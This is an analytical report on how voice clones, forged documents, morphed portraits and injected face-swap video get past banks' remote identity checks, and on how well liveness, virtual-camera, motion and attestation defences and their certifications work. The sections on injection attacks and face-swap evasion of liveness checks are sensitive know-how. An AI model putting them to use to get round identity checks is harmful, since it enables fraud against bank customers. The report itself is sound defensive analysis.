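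Detectors can be trained on unfamiliar clones, but Hong and colleagues point out that new cloning methods appear monthly, while retraining can take months or years. More training data doesn't always help, either. Wang and colleagues trained one detector on different combinations of ASVspoof data and tested it on 14 collections. With the newest training data alone, the equal error rate over all the tests was 15.2%. Adding the 2015 data lowered it to 12.7%, but adding the 2019 data as well raised it to 14.1%.

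A bank can ask callers to repeat a randomly chosen phrase. This stops a thief who has only a recording of Ana, so HSBC's fixed phrase looks like a weak choice. Random phrases are much less effective against cloning, because the thief can type the phrase into a text-to-speech system, or say it and use voice conversion to sound like Ana. Either method may cause a delay, so the bank could set a time limit, but slow or elderly customers would sometimes miss it.

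The bank can also check evidence from the call itself, such as whether it comes from Ana's registered phone, and a better voice clone doesn't help a thief pass these checks. Woolham (2023), a consultant at Capco, recommends using data about the customer and the session to decide when to ask for further proof, because asking on every call would annoy customers. Phone companies can supply some of this evidence by attaching a verified identity to a call before anyone answers (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). According to the same article, branded calling, which shows the caller's name and purpose on the screen, can't stop an impersonator once the conversation has begun. Neither article measures how much fraud these signals prevent.

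### Which banks still use voice checks?

On its web page, HSBC offers Voice ID to customers in the UK, the Channel Islands and the Isle of Man. Its brand first direct was also still using voice checks in a case the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service decided in early 2026 (*DRN-5929733*). A customer who had failed the check complained that the system struggled with regional accents. The ombudsman found no evidence of this and thought poor reception might have been to blame.

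She also wrote that a voice "cannot be guessed or imitated like a password or PIN". The experiments with cloned voices contradict this. Customers whose voices are cloned also can't change them the way they could change a stolen password.

After the voice check failed in this case, an employee tried to ask the customer some questions and then offered to transfer him to a colleague. Banks need another way to verify people who have a cold or a bad line, but a thief can use it too. If the questions are easier to pass than the voice check, a thief can fail the voice check on purpose, and a better spoof detector won't protect the account.

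HSBC UK (2021) reported that its Voice ID check had more than 2.8 million active users and had stopped almost £249 million of attempted fraud in a year. It also reported that attempted telephone fraud had fallen by half. The bank's own figures leave out any impostors the system accepted and predate the current generation of cloning systems, so they aren't good evidence that the check still works.

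IAPP's *Reporter hacks into own bank account using AI-generated voice recording* (2023) describes how a journalist got into his own Lloyds Bank account with a recording from a free AI voice service. One success shows that the attack was possible, but not how often it would work for a thief, who might not have the journalist's other account details.

PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Says AI Has ‘Defeated’ Bank Voice ID Protections* reports the OpenAI chief executive's warning of an impending fraud crisis, made in a discussion with Michelle Bowman, the US Federal Reserve's head of bank supervision. The research supports his claim only for voice matching used alone, and doesn't show that clones regularly defeat a bank that also checks for synthetic speech, limits attempts and recognises the customer's phone.

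Evidence about other banks is mostly second-hand. Kamel and colleagues' survey lists JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo and TD Bank as users of voice authentication, along with Bank of Ireland, which invested €34 million in 2024. Its trade and news sources don't establish that all four banks still used it in late 2026. The survey also reports that European regulators have questioned whether a voice alone proves identity strongly enough for payments, which pushes banks towards using voice as one check among several.

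Amazon, a large supplier, has left the market. It stopped accepting new customers for its call-centre voice check in May 2025 and set 20 May 2026 as the end of support, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop* (2025). Banks using the check had a year to find another supplier or do without. We can't tell from Amazon's decision which they chose. Banks rarely publish audits of their voice systems, so a bank could restrict or drop the check without outsiders noticing.

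## How do forged faces and documents pass remote identity checks?

A voice check compares the caller with a recording the bank already holds. When Ana applies for her first account from her phone, the bank has nothing of hers to compare, so it relies on an identity document and a selfie that she sends in. A thief can also send in a document and selfie under Ana's name. If the bank opens the account, the thief can take out a loan that the bank will expect Ana to repay, or a gang can use the account to receive stolen money.

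### What the bank assumes at each step

Banks call remote identity checks know-your-customer (KYC) checks. The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) describes the two usual steps: checking the identity document and comparing the applicant's face with the portrait on it. Signs of a forged document include the wrong typeface and a visible edge around the portrait. The bank may also use liveness detection, which tests whether a living person is in front of the camera at that moment.

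The document check relies on forgeries leaving traces in a photograph. The face match relies on the portrait showing only the document's rightful owner. Liveness detection relies on the pictures coming from the phone's camera and on fake faces looking different from real ones. The table shows which checks an attacker has to get past, with the face-match threshold again set at 0.60.

| Applicant | Document check | Face match | Liveness detection |
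|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Passes | Passes (0.75) | Passes |
| A thief with Ana's passport and their own face | Passes | Fails (0.20) | Passes |
| A thief with Ana's passport and a forged video of her face | Passes | Passes | Must be fooled |
| A thief who has put their own portrait on a copy of Ana's passport | Must be fooled | Passes | Passes |
| An invented person with a generated passport and face | Must be fooled | Passes | Must be fooled |
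| Carl, with Dina's genuine passport and a portrait that blends their faces | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The face match stops only a thief who forges neither the face nor the document. In every other row of the table, the attacker has made the face on camera match the photo on the document before the system compares them.

The table also shows why a bank can't add up the strengths of its checks. Suppose the document check misses 5% of altered passports and liveness detection misses 20% of forged videos. A thief who has Ana's real passport only needs a forged video, so he succeeds 20% of the time, even if the bank improves its document check to miss only 1%. Both checks help only against the invented person, who would have to fool both. At the original 5% miss rate, that person would get through 1% of the time if the two checks failed independently.

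### Why face matching fails when the attacker supplies both pictures

When a customer logs in, the bank compares their selfie with a template it made at enrolment. A thief can change the selfie but not the template. At account opening, the thief also supplies the document photo, so they can choose both images the bank compares.

A stricter threshold doesn't solve this, because a forged passport photo and selfie can match better than genuine ones. Ana's passport photo may be nine years old, and she may have taken her selfie in a dark hallway. A forger can show an invented face at the same age and in the same light in both images. Raising the threshold from 0.60 to 0.80 would normally reject Ana but might not affect the invented applicant.

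In *Deepfake Bank Fraud*, Brightside, a company that sells training against phone scams, distinguishes a test of consistency from a test of presence. A face match tests whether two pictures agree, not whether either shows somebody who is really there. A thief who puts their own portrait on someone else's passport can pass both tests, because they match the portrait and are a living person in front of a real camera, so the bank also has to establish that the document is genuine.

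A bank can guard against forged portraits by getting the portrait from a source that the thief doesn't control. Many passports and identity cards contain a chip that holds the portrait with a digital signature from the issuing state, and many phones can read it. If a forger changes the portrait, the signature no longer matches. A thief who has only a scan of a victim's passport has no chip to present.

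Reading a passport's chip doesn't stop a thief who has stolen the passport and forges its owner's face. Some customers have an older document or a phone that can't read chips, so the bank needs another way to check their identity. A thief can ask for that check too, just as a caller can fail a voice check on purpose to reach easier questions.

### Altered and generated documents

A forger who applies remotely needs only an image that looks like a photograph of a real document, rather than a physical copy that feels right and has a hologram that changes when a bank clerk tilts it. The bank can ask for a video of the applicant tilting the document, but the forger may feed in a false video. Injection attacks can therefore target the document step as well as the selfie.

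An altered document is a real one that has been edited, usually to change the portrait or name. Its number is valid, so it passes a check against the issuer's records, but the edit may leave traces. A generated document isn't an edited version of a real one, so it has no boundaries between original and altered parts. The issuer has no record of it, but the bank can discover this only if it can check with the issuer.

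When a forger invents a person, there is no impersonated victim to report the fraud, as Ana might if a lender wrote to her about a false account. The bank may see no sign of a problem until the loan goes unpaid, and it may then record an ordinary default. As with missed card frauds, the bank's next model is then trained on a wrong label.

### How one portrait can match two people

A morphed portrait blends two faces so that it resembles both. Suppose Dina applies for a passport in a country that lets applicants bring their own photograph, and she submits a blend of her face and Carl's. If the official accepts it as a picture of Dina, the state issues a genuine passport that Carl can also use.

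The similarity formula helps to explain why this works. Treat the two faces as lists of numbers, **a** and **b**, each of length 1, with a similarity of s. In an ideal blend, the portrait's list lies exactly halfway between them. Its similarity to either face is then:

(1 + s) / √(2 + 2s) = √((1 + s) / 2)

Dina and Carl are no more alike than most strangers, with s = 0.20. The blend's similarity to each of them is √0.60, or about 0.77, well above the threshold of 0.60, so it matches both of them even though they clearly fail to match each other.

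In practice the score would be lower, because Carl has to take a new selfie. If his selfies normally score 0.75 against an ordinary photo of him, his score against the blend is roughly 0.75 × 0.77 = 0.58, just below the threshold. He would need a partner whose similarity to him is at least 0.28 instead of 0.20. Real blends mix photographs rather than lists of numbers, so they don't fall exactly midway between the two faces. The calculation suggests that accomplices who look a little alike have a much better chance, but it can't be used to estimate how often real morphs succeed.

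A bank can do little about a morphed passport, whose portrait blends two people's faces, because the document is genuine and the person presenting it passes the liveness check. Checking the chip doesn't help, because it contains a correctly signed copy of the same portrait. Passport offices can prevent this fraud more effectively by taking applicants' photographs themselves.

### How a forged face reaches the bank

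In a presentation attack, the camera that films the fake also records clues such as reflections, the edge of a screen or the flatness of a print. An injection attack bypasses the camera, so none of these clues appear. A detector trained on printed photos and screens may therefore miss an injected video. Slides from iProov (2023), a company that sells face verification, suggest looking for injection in the pictures or in the technical data that accompanies them.

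The same slides describe presentation attacks as limited to one at a time and injection attacks as unlimited in scale, because attackers can automate them. A program can send a thousand videos in a day, but injection attacks on banks are still limited because each application needs a plausible identity document and the thief needs a use for each account.

Face-swap software replaces the face in a video with another person's while keeping the original expressions and movements. A thief can play the result on a screen in front of the camera or inject it directly into the app's video feed. Some liveness tests stop a still photo by asking the user to blink or turn their head. A live face swap can pass these tests because the victim's face on the video follows the thief's movements.

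The problem is older than the current generation of video models. In *Seeing is Living?* (2022), Li, Wang and colleagues used a testing program called LiveBugger to send synthetic faces to commercial liveness services. Most had no protection against deepfakes. A service with some protection could still miss poor fakes while catching high-quality ones, perhaps because its developers had trained it mainly on the better fakes.

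### Forty-seven accounts at ABN AMRO

In May 2024, the Dutch finance minister told parliament that a reported case of hackers copying people's faces and emptying their bank accounts had not happened in Europe or at a Dutch bank (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid De Vree (PVV) aan de Minister van Financiën*, 2024). In 2025, a man in Amsterdam used doctored selfies to open dozens of accounts at ABN AMRO, one of the largest banks in the Netherlands.

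DutchNews.nl's *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs* describes the man's trial in March 2026. ABN AMRO asked applicants for a photo of an identity document and a selfie, and he submitted other people's documents with altered images of his own face. Some of the documents came from social media, and others from people who had answered an advertisement for a flat in Amsterdam and sent a copy of their identity document when asked.

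He told the court that he knew nothing about the deepfakes. He said that he had photographed himself for a job making AI-generated TikTok videos, and that somebody else had taken over his computer remotely and made the images. But investigators had found several of the photographs and documents on his phone, and he had transferred money to some of the accounts.

On 17 June the court sentenced him to 30 months in prison, six of them suspended, as prosecutors had requested. Prosecutors had alleged 46 accounts at the trial, but the broadcaster NOS reported 47 in its story on the verdict, which the news aggregator Drimble carried as *2,5 jaar cel voor man die foto's vervalste om bankrekeningen te openen* (2026).

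He also has to pay the bank just over €13,000, more than the €6,240 prosecutors had asked for, according to Drimble's *Celstraf voor oplichten van ABN Amro met behulp van deepfakes* (2026). The payment comes to about €280 per account and compensates the bank, not the people criminals robbed using the accounts. Drimble's *Man opende 47 bankrekeningen bij ABN Amro met deepfake-foto's van slachtoffers* (2026) reports that the accounts were used for bank-helpdesk fraud, among other things. In this fraud, a caller pretends to work for the victim's bank and persuades them to move their money. Brightside adds that prosecutors linked cash deposits into the accounts to money laundering, and that cameras had filmed the man depositing large sums.

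The doctored selfies had an advantage over Carl's morphed passport. Brightside describes each one as a blend of the man's face with the portrait on the document, and the bank then compared the blend with that same portrait. In the idealised calculation, this comparison scores 0.77, whereas one that involves a new selfie scores 0.58.

The fraud was discovered when one application combined a woman's document with a selfie that showed a man. According to Brightside, a human reviewer noticed the mismatch after the automated check had accepted it. This is plausible, because a matching model only measures how close two lists of numbers are, so a blended face can pass and still look like a man to a person.

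As Brightside also points out, it isn't publicly known how the man delivered the selfies. He may have shown them to a camera, injected them or uploaded them, so the case shows that doctored selfies got through a bank's live check but isn't evidence of how well injection attacks work. It also doesn't provide a success rate, because the reports give the number of accounts he opened but not the number of applications that failed.

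A similar case in Hong Kong gives a rough success rate. Brightside reports that police there arrested eight people in April 2025 over 44 account applications made with 21 stolen identity cards. About 30 succeeded, or 68%. All 44 came from one group, and police may have missed other attempts, so the rate may not hold for banks elsewhere. It is still far higher than the rate at which ordinary strangers pass a face match.

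### Could the bank have noticed the same face?

A thief who blends their own face into every selfie leaves something behind. Suppose the man made one blend with Ana's portrait and another with Ben's, and that all three faces have a similarity of 0.20 to each other. The similarity between the two blends is then:

(1 + 3 × 0.20) / (2 + 2 × 0.20) = 1.6 / 2.4 ≈ 0.67

Ana's and Ben's faces score 0.20 against each other, but their supposed selfies score 0.67, which is enough for a match. A bank that compares each new selfie with earlier ones could discover that two customers with different names seem to share a face.

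False alarms limit this search. If the model wrongly matches one pair of strangers in 10,000, the most that NIST's guidelines allow, comparing a new applicant with five million customers would produce about 500 false matches. Comparing them with only the last 1,000 applicants would produce at least one false match for about one applicant in ten. The bank could raise the threshold for this search, but not by much before it missed the blends that score 0.67. Twins would also still trigger false matches. The search would miss a thief who used a complete face swap, because the pictures would contain nothing of the thief's own face to match.

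When ABN AMRO introduced phone sign-up, applicants sent a photo of their document, a selfie and a payment of one cent from an existing account, according to Biometric Update's *ABN Amro banking customers can confirm ID with a selfie*. If a bank checks that the name on the paying account matches the document, a thief needs control of an account in the victim's name before they can open another, however good their face swap is. But the payment check excludes people who have no bank account yet, and a thief who opens a false account at a bank with weak checks could use it to pass the payment check at other banks.

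### What can the available tools do?

The World Economic Forum's study comes from its Cybercrime Atlas project, which collected tools that people discussed on criminal forums, messaging channels and social media between July 2024 and April 2025. It covers 17 face-swap tools and eight camera-injection tools.

| Capability | Number of tools |
|---|---|
| Face-swap tools | 17 |
| Swap faces in real time | 5 |
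| Swap faces in real time and can feed the result into a live check | 3 |
| Preserve fine facial expressions | 6 |
| Handle difficult lighting better than the rest | 2 |
| Camera-injection tools | 8 |
| Can stream live video | 3 |
| Partly keep time with an app's instructions | 1 |

The study rates the risk as highest when a face-swap tool combines real-time swapping, a way into the verification session and convincing expressions. At most three of the 17 tools had all of these, so by this measure most posed little immediate threat to a live check. About 11 were meant for entertainment and social media, and the two that handled lighting better did so mainly in still pictures or recorded video.

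The face-swap figures come entirely from the tools' own websites and documentation, because the researchers didn't test the makers' claims. The true number of dangerous tools could be lower, because sellers might exaggerate, or higher, because the maker of an entertainment app has no reason to mention that it can fool a bank.

The part on camera injection draws on more direct observation, though the researchers didn't test the tools against every commercial product. Most of the eight tools had trouble responding in time when an app asked for an unpredictable movement. They sometimes got past browser-based checks, but generally failed against in-app verification software that checks for tampering.

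The study concludes that the evaluation of 25 tools has shown that even moderately good face swaps, combined with camera injection, can deceive certain biometric systems. But the evaluation was based on documentation, so it can't show this for the face swaps. The claim may well be true, since the ABN AMRO selfies didn't have to fool an attentive human either, but the support for it comes from criminal cases and tests on working systems.

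The selection is also old for a fast-moving field. In January 2026 the researchers expected realism and access to improve over the next 12 to 15 months, and most of that time has passed. The finding that only a few tools could swap faces convincingly in real time is therefore a poor guide to what criminals can use in December 2026.

The study also cites figures on the growth of injection attacks from two suppliers of identity checks, both of which sell protection against these attacks. iProov reported a rise of 783% in 2024, and Jumio reported a rise of 88% in 2025. A rise of 783% means almost nine times as many attacks, but the number could have grown from 10 to 88 or from 10,000 to 88,000. The suppliers can count only the attacks they detect, so better detection also increases the reported rise.

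### A demonstration from a company that sells the defence

Mitchell (2025), in *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools*, describes one direct attack on an identity check. Testers combined a face swap with software that took the place of a phone's camera. In a test environment, they passed the liveness check and completed the identity check under a false name. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, added the case to ATLAS, its public collection of attacks on AI systems, in December 2025.

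The testers worked for iProov, which supplied the case to MITRE. Their demonstration supports the claim that an injected face swap can defeat a liveness check on a phone. iProov's announcement (2025) goes further, calling the weakness critical and describing users worldwide as exposed. A success in a test environment doesn't show how many banks have the same weakness or how often a thief would succeed before a bank noticed.

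iProov has a commercial interest in the result, but that doesn't make the attack any less real. It's more likely to affect which attacks the public hears about. A company that sells protection against injection has every reason to publish an injection attack, and little reason to publish one that its own product would miss. An altered passport presented by a living thief, for example, would pass even a perfect liveness check.

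## What do liveness tests and camera-integrity checks catch?

A bank that opens accounts remotely can check for a false face by examining the picture, the applicant's movements, the device that sent the picture, or the accompanying document. These checks use different evidence, so a trick that fools one may not fool another.

| Check | What it observes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Passive image analysis | Seams, odd textures and lighting in the picture | Fakes with faults that were absent from its training data |
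| Comparison with the registered photo | Whether the face in the video keeps matching the photo | A photo that the thief has replaced with their own |
| Requested gestures | Whether the face moves as asked, and whether the picture breaks up | A live face swap that copies the thief's movements cleanly |
| Virtual-camera detection | How the camera responds to new settings | A screen or mask in front of a real camera |
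| Phone motion | Whether the phone moves as it would in a hand | False video on a phone that somebody is really holding |
| Device attestation | Whether the phone and app are unmodified | A screen or mask in front of an unmodified phone |
| Reading the passport chip | Whether the issuing state signed the data | A stolen passport, or a signed portrait that blends two faces |

### Searching the picture for traces

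Passive image analysis requires only a selfie or video from the applicant. A model trained on real and fake faces checks it for faults such as a seam around a swapped face. Like a speech spoof detector, the model may miss fakes made with programs whose output was not in its training data.

A bank also has a picture that a general deepfake detector lacks, namely the portrait on the document or in the customer's file. Amada, Kakizaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Deepfake Detection for Electronic Know Your Customer Systems Using Registered Images*, built a detector that uses it. A face-recognition model, f, turns the portrait p and each video frame xₜ into lists of numbers. The detector then calculates two differences for each frame:

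aₜ = f(xₜ) − f(p)

dₜ = f(xₜ₊₁) − f(xₜ)

Here aₜ measures how far the face is from the portrait, and dₜ measures how much the face changes by the next frame. A real face should stay fairly steady by both measures, while a fake may flicker. A recurrent network classifies the video using these differences over 64 frames.

The researchers, from NEC and the University of Tokyo, trained the detector on 403 real and 850 fake videos sampled from a Korean collection. They tested it on videos of 40 other people from that collection and on three other collections. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC) for this detector, for one that examines single frames without a portrait, and for an older one that also uses a reference picture.

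| Test videos | New detector | Single frames | Older detector with reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean collection | 95.7% | 95.4% | not reported |
| Celebrities on YouTube | 75.9% | 83.7% | 96.1% |
| Consenting actors | 85.3% | 92.7% | 97.2% |
| Deliberately degraded videos | 80.2% | 80.2% | 62.0% |

On clean videos from unfamiliar collections, the new detector did worse than the other two. Its advantage appeared when the picture was poor, and a thief, who chooses the camera, can easily send a blurred one. Heavy blurring of the celebrity videos lowered its AUC by only 4.3 points, but lowered the single-frame detector's by 29, to little better than guessing.

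The results also depended on which frames the detector used. Sampling frames at random instead of in sequence raised the AUC on the degraded videos from 80% to 91%, a bigger change than most of the differences between detectors.

All the fakes came from existing collections, so nobody had designed one to fool this detector. The portraits were frames from other videos of the same person, which are probably easier to match than a nine-year-old passport photo. The method also assumes the portrait is genuine, so it can't catch a thief who has put their own portrait on a copy of Ana's passport.

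### Asking the applicant to move

A bank can ask applicants to turn their head, smile or cover an eye in an unpredictable order. This stops a prerecorded video, but it helps against a live face swap only if the movement visibly distorts the swapped face.

*Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026) tested which gestures help a detector spot face swaps. Six volunteers each recorded 6 genuine sessions and 12 in which a program replaced their face with another person's, making 108 sessions in total. The researchers used two face-swap programs and the faces of 24 other people, and injected the altered video through a virtual camera. In each session, the volunteer held still for two seconds and then made five, six or nine gestures. A publicly available detector that had not been trained on either program's output scored the frames.

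The detector's AUC was 0.878 when the volunteers held still and 0.988 when the researchers averaged its scores over all the gestures. This means that, of the 2,592 possible pairs of one genuine session and one attack (36 × 72), the detector ranked about 316 the wrong way round when the volunteers held still and about 31 with averaging.

The gestures may not deserve all the credit. The next table shows the AUC for each kind of gesture by itself.

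| Gesture | First program | Second program |
|---|---|---|
| Holding still | 0.847 | 0.910 |
| Changing expression | 0.871 | 0.924 |
| Turning or leaning the head | 0.927 | 0.943 |
| Covering part of the face | 0.882 | 0.840 |
| Two actions at once | 0.932 | 0.867 |

No kind of gesture came close to 0.988. Averaging over several gestures also gives the detector much more video than two seconds of holding still, which makes the average steadier. The study had no equally long recording of people holding still, so it can't separate the effect of movement from that of longer video.

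With only six people, most of the differences in the table could be due to chance. The clearest one is that covering the face made the second program's fakes harder to detect, which is discouraging for banks. That program had a setting on that keeps a hand visible in front of the swapped face. Firc and colleagues didn't repeat the test without the setting, so they can't be sure it was responsible, but a bank could easily be testing for a fault that face-swap programs have already fixed.

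Average response time also distinguished attacks from genuine sessions, with an AUC of 0.732 when used alone. Genuine users took a median of 3.1 seconds to complete a gesture, compared with 4.0 and 3.6 seconds with the two face-swap programs. All six volunteers were slower when using a face swap, by 0.2 to 1.6 seconds. Part of the delay came from generating and transmitting the false video, so a thief with a faster computer might reduce it. The researchers discarded sessions that timed out and did not record how many there were.

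The complete system, which combined the detectors with a check that the applicant had performed each gesture, accepted 2 of the 72 attacks (2.8%) and rejected 4 of the 36 genuine sessions (11.1%). With so few genuine sessions, the true rejection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 26%. The attackers had to keep their settings fixed, so a thief who could adapt them to the detector might succeed more often.

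### Testing the camera instead of the face

Virtual-camera detection checks how the camera behaves and doesn't examine the face. A website can request a change in the camera's picture size or frame rate. A real camera has to reconfigure its hardware, which often takes time. Because a virtual camera is a program, it may respond almost at once, or report a change that it hasn't made.

*Virtual camera detection* (Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from two sessions on the same operating system and browser. When the website requested a picture 640 pixels high, the real camera delivered it. The virtual camera delivered one 360 pixels high and responded 57 times as fast. Cameras and browsers vary too much for one such clue to be reliable, so the researchers, who work for Verigram, trained gradient-boosted trees on the responses to many requests. They had 30,000 genuine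 sessions and 2,812 attacks, and kept a fifth of the data for the final test.

| Attacks accepted | Genuine users rejected |
|---|---|
| 10% | 14.6% |
| 1% | 68.3% |
| 0.1% | 91.7% |

Kurmankhojayev and colleagues' own figures make it hard to accept their claim that the model could screen users without much inconvenience to genuine ones. Suppose a bank receives 10,000 applications, 100 of them with injected video. At the most lenient setting in the table, the model catches 90 attacks but also flags about 1,445 genuine applicants, so only 6% of the people it flags are attackers. A bank could use a flag to justify another check, but not to refuse somebody.

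The strictest setting also rests on very little evidence, because the test data contained about 560 attacks, and 0.1% of 560 is less than one. The researchers report that a larger training set gave noticeably better results, but they don't say how much better.

In 2,078 of the 2,812 attack sessions, the camera's name didn't identify the software, often because somebody had hidden it behind an ordinary label such as "front". Renaming the camera wouldn't have fooled the model, which doesn't use camera names. But the researchers didn't test an attacker who falsifies the camera's responses. They argue that this would probably take more effort than it is worth. That may be true for a thief opening a single account, but a programmer who works out how to do it can sell the method to many thieves. The model also misses false video that enters the system without passing through a virtual camera.

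### What the phone's movement adds

When Ana takes a selfie, she raises her phone, holds it steady and lowers it again. The phone's accelerometer can record this movement without her doing anything extra. If the video comes from a phone on a stand, or from a computer imitating a phone, the usual movement is missing.

In *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks*, Rantahalvari, Silvén and colleagues (2026) recorded 375 genuine selfies by 30 people, all seated and using the same phone. They used 35 stand-ins for injection attacks instead of real ones. The detector with the lowest overall false acceptance rate rejected 2.4% of genuine selfies, and the table shows how many of the stand-ins it accepted.

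| Stand-in for an attack | Attempts | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Phone on a table or mount, filming another screen | 6 | 0 |
| Phone in a hand, filming another screen | 11 | 2 |
| Genuine movement, shifted by 1.5 to 3 seconds | 18 | 14 |

The reported false acceptance rate of 32% gives each kind of attack equal weight. The detector accepted 16 of the 35 attempts, so the rate is 46% if each attempt counts equally. Neither figure predicts the rate at a bank, because thieves choose their own mix of attacks.

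A thief could defeat the check by holding the phone normally while software replaces the camera's picture. Rantahalvari and colleagues explicitly exclude this attack, along with forged motion data. They cite earlier researchers who fed false motion readings to Android apps without modifying the phone, although some of their methods no longer work. Of the 18 attempts with shifted movement, 14 passed, which suggests that a forger wouldn't need precise timing. Motion is therefore most useful against simple, automated attacks whose makers haven't planned for a motion check.

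### Signed statements from phones and passports

Device attestation is a hardware-backed statement that the phone and the app are unmodified. The phone keeps a secret key in protected hardware, where even the phone's owner can't read it. The bank sends a new random number, and the phone returns that number with a description of its software, both signed with the key. The bank checks the signature and the number. A thief can't reuse an old statement from an unmodified phone, because it would contain the wrong number.

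This defence targets attacks like one that Rantahalvari and colleagues cite, in which researchers modified an Android phone to send prepared video to an identity-checking app instead of the live picture. The defence fails if a thief finds a flaw in the protected hardware or the software that describes the phone. None of the four studies measured how often that happens.

Attestation also can't show what is in front of the lens. A thief can use a new, unmodified phone to film a face swap on another screen. But this is a presentation attack rather than an injection attack, and it leaves visible traces that image analysis can find. Each check therefore covers some of the other's weaknesses.

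The signature on a passport chip proves that the issuing state wrote the data, but an exact copy of the data carries the same valid signature. Somebody who has read Ana's chip once could save the contents and submit them later without the passport. Some chips prevent this by using their own secret key to respond to a new random number, much as a phone does in attestation. The European standards body ETSI (2025) requires identity checks that rely on a chip to protect against copied data, but acknowledges that this can be difficult if the chip has no way to reveal cloning. Some countries also restrict access to the chips in their identity cards.

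ETSI's specification, TS 119 461, is stricter about printed documents. A fully automated remote check must use the digital document, normally read from the chip. If the applicant shows a printed document, a person must take part in the check and the applicant must film the document live. The check must cover at least three security features, including two that change appearance as the document moves. A still photo of the document is not enough, so a check like the one that accepted 47 false customers at ABN AMRO would not comply.

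The specification covers trust services, such as companies that issue certificates for electronic signatures. A European Union regulation makes it the reference standard, with some adaptations, for checking the identity of people who receive the most trusted kind of certificate. The specification doesn't cover banks opening accounts, though they may buy identity checks from suppliers that also serve trust services.

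### What does a certificate prove?

ISO/IEC 30107-3 describes how to test a product against presentation attacks. CEN/TS 18099, *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), does the same for injection attacks and expressly leaves presentation attacks to the ISO standard. Firc and colleagues note that injection through a virtual camera is outside the ISO standard's scope. A product can therefore pass every presentation attack test without being tested against injected video.

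Liveness tests and camera-integrity checks are easy to confuse. Biometric Update's *Namirial obtains ETSI certification for remote identity proofing* assigns each standard to the wrong kind of attack. Buyers may also overlook injection attacks. In Biometric Update's *Injection attack detection critical to digital security yet often misunderstood*, Victor Mendez of the company Verifyo complains that most purchasing checklists cover liveness detection but not virtual cameras. A bank should look for separate certificates for liveness and injection detection, such as those obtained by the company ShareID (Liang, 2026, *ShareID secures high-level certification across PAD and IAD standards*).

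Even the right certificate covers only the attacks that a laboratory tried, on one version of the product. Suppose a laboratory makes n attempts and all of them fail. If each attempt has the same chance p of success, the highest value of p that is still plausible at the usual 95% level satisfies:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If 100 attempts all fail, similar attacks could still succeed about 3% of the time, though the true rate may be much lower. The test is even weaker evidence about attacks that didn't exist at the time. CEN's document also doesn't cover how well a product implements the cryptography that attestation depends on.

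ETSI requires an accredited laboratory to test injection detection before the end of 2026 and at least every two years after that. The basic level of identity checking requires level 2 of CEN/TS 18099, and the extended level requires level 3. Presentation-attack detection must be tested under ISO/IEC 19989-3 by the same deadline. The deadline still applied in October, according to *QTSPs face end-2026 deadline for biometric attack testing under eIDAS* (Singal, 2026). Some laboratories were late to offer injection-detection testing. *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (Biometric Update, 2026) announced one laboratory's service only in June.

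Face-swap software can change a lot in two years, and ETSI separately requires providers to keep their defences up to date between tests. ETSI doesn't set a maximum share of attacks that a product may accept. Each provider sets its own target, which must at least match industry best practice.

No international standard for detecting injection attacks is finished yet. ISO's *Biometric data injection attack detection* lists ISO/IEC 25456 as a working draft, and the article about iBeta gives 2027 as the planned year of publication. According to Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*, the ISO standard builds on the European document and will probably give more weight to attacks that are harder to detect. ETSI's specification may change too, since Innovatrics' *ETSI TS 119 461* describes the planned successor as a draft under review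 in July 2026.

ETSI's specification sets biometric requirements only for faces, so it offers no test for voice checks, which NIST's guidelines rule out.

### Who gets turned away?

Each extra check can also reject genuine customers. Suppose a bank requires applicants to pass the gesture test, the motion check and the most lenient virtual-camera check, and that the three make independent mistakes. The share of genuine applicants who pass all three is:

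0.889 × 0.976 × 0.854 ≈ 0.74

The bank would turn away about a quarter of its honest applicants. It can reduce that share by combining the scores into one decision or by sending doubtful cases to an employee. It can also let applicants try again, but that gives thieves another attempt too, and ETSI requires a limit on retries.

The checks' mistakes are unlikely to be independent. An old phone with a poor camera and a slow connection could make an applicant fail several checks at once. Fewer applicants would then be rejected in total than if the mistakes were independent, but the same people would be rejected repeatedly.

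An overall rejection rate can hide a much higher rate in one group. If a check rejects 3% of nine-tenths of applicants and 30% of the remaining tenth, its overall rate is 5.7%, which looks reasonable. None of the four studies reports rejection rates by skin colour, age or disability. A test needs about 430 genuine sessions from each group to distinguish reliably between a 5% rejection rate in one and a 10% rate in another. Firc and colleagues' study had 36 genuine sessions in total, and its six volunteers all came from one broad ethnic group.

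Some problems are predictable without a large trial. A person who can't turn their neck or raise an arm may fail the gesture test. Someone who puts the phone on a stand because their hands shake will produce the same kind of still recording as the attacks that the motion detector caught every time.

Uncommon software can also count against honest users. The virtual-camera data contained 225 attacks from Linux computers but only 9 genuine sessions. The researchers didn't use the operating system's name as a feature, but cameras respond differently on different systems, so the model may still have learned to associate Linux with attacks. Nine genuine sessions are too few to measure how often it would reject honest Linux users.

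Attestation, like chip reading, excludes people whose phones lack the necessary hardware. ETSI requires at least one route that people with disabilities can use, in line with applicable law, and recommends letting applicants choose when there are several. A bank could offer a branch visit or a video call with a trained employee, though either costs more than another automated check.

Certification puts little pressure on suppliers to reject fewer genuine users. ETSI's rules require a provider to meet its own target for the share of presentation attacks it accepts, but only recommend that it meet its target for the share of genuine users it rejects. A bank comparing products therefore needs both rates, measured at the same threshold, with the rejection rate broken down by customer group and type of phone.

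## Can an intruder imitate the customer's device and behaviour?

Few customers would accept a video face check at every login. With risk-based authentication, a bank asks for a second check, such as a code sent to the phone, only if the device, network, location or time looks unusual. A thief who knows the password can try to make all of these signals look familiar.

### How a familiar login skips the second check

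Wiefling, Jørgensen and colleagues (2022), in *Pump Up Password Security!*, tested a scoring model that they believe Google, Amazon and LinkedIn have used in some form. For a login by Ana with features x₁, x₂ and so on, the risk score is:

S = [p(x₁) / p(x₁ | Ana)] · [p(x₂) / p(x₂ | Ana)] · … · [p(Ana | attack) / p(Ana | genuine)]

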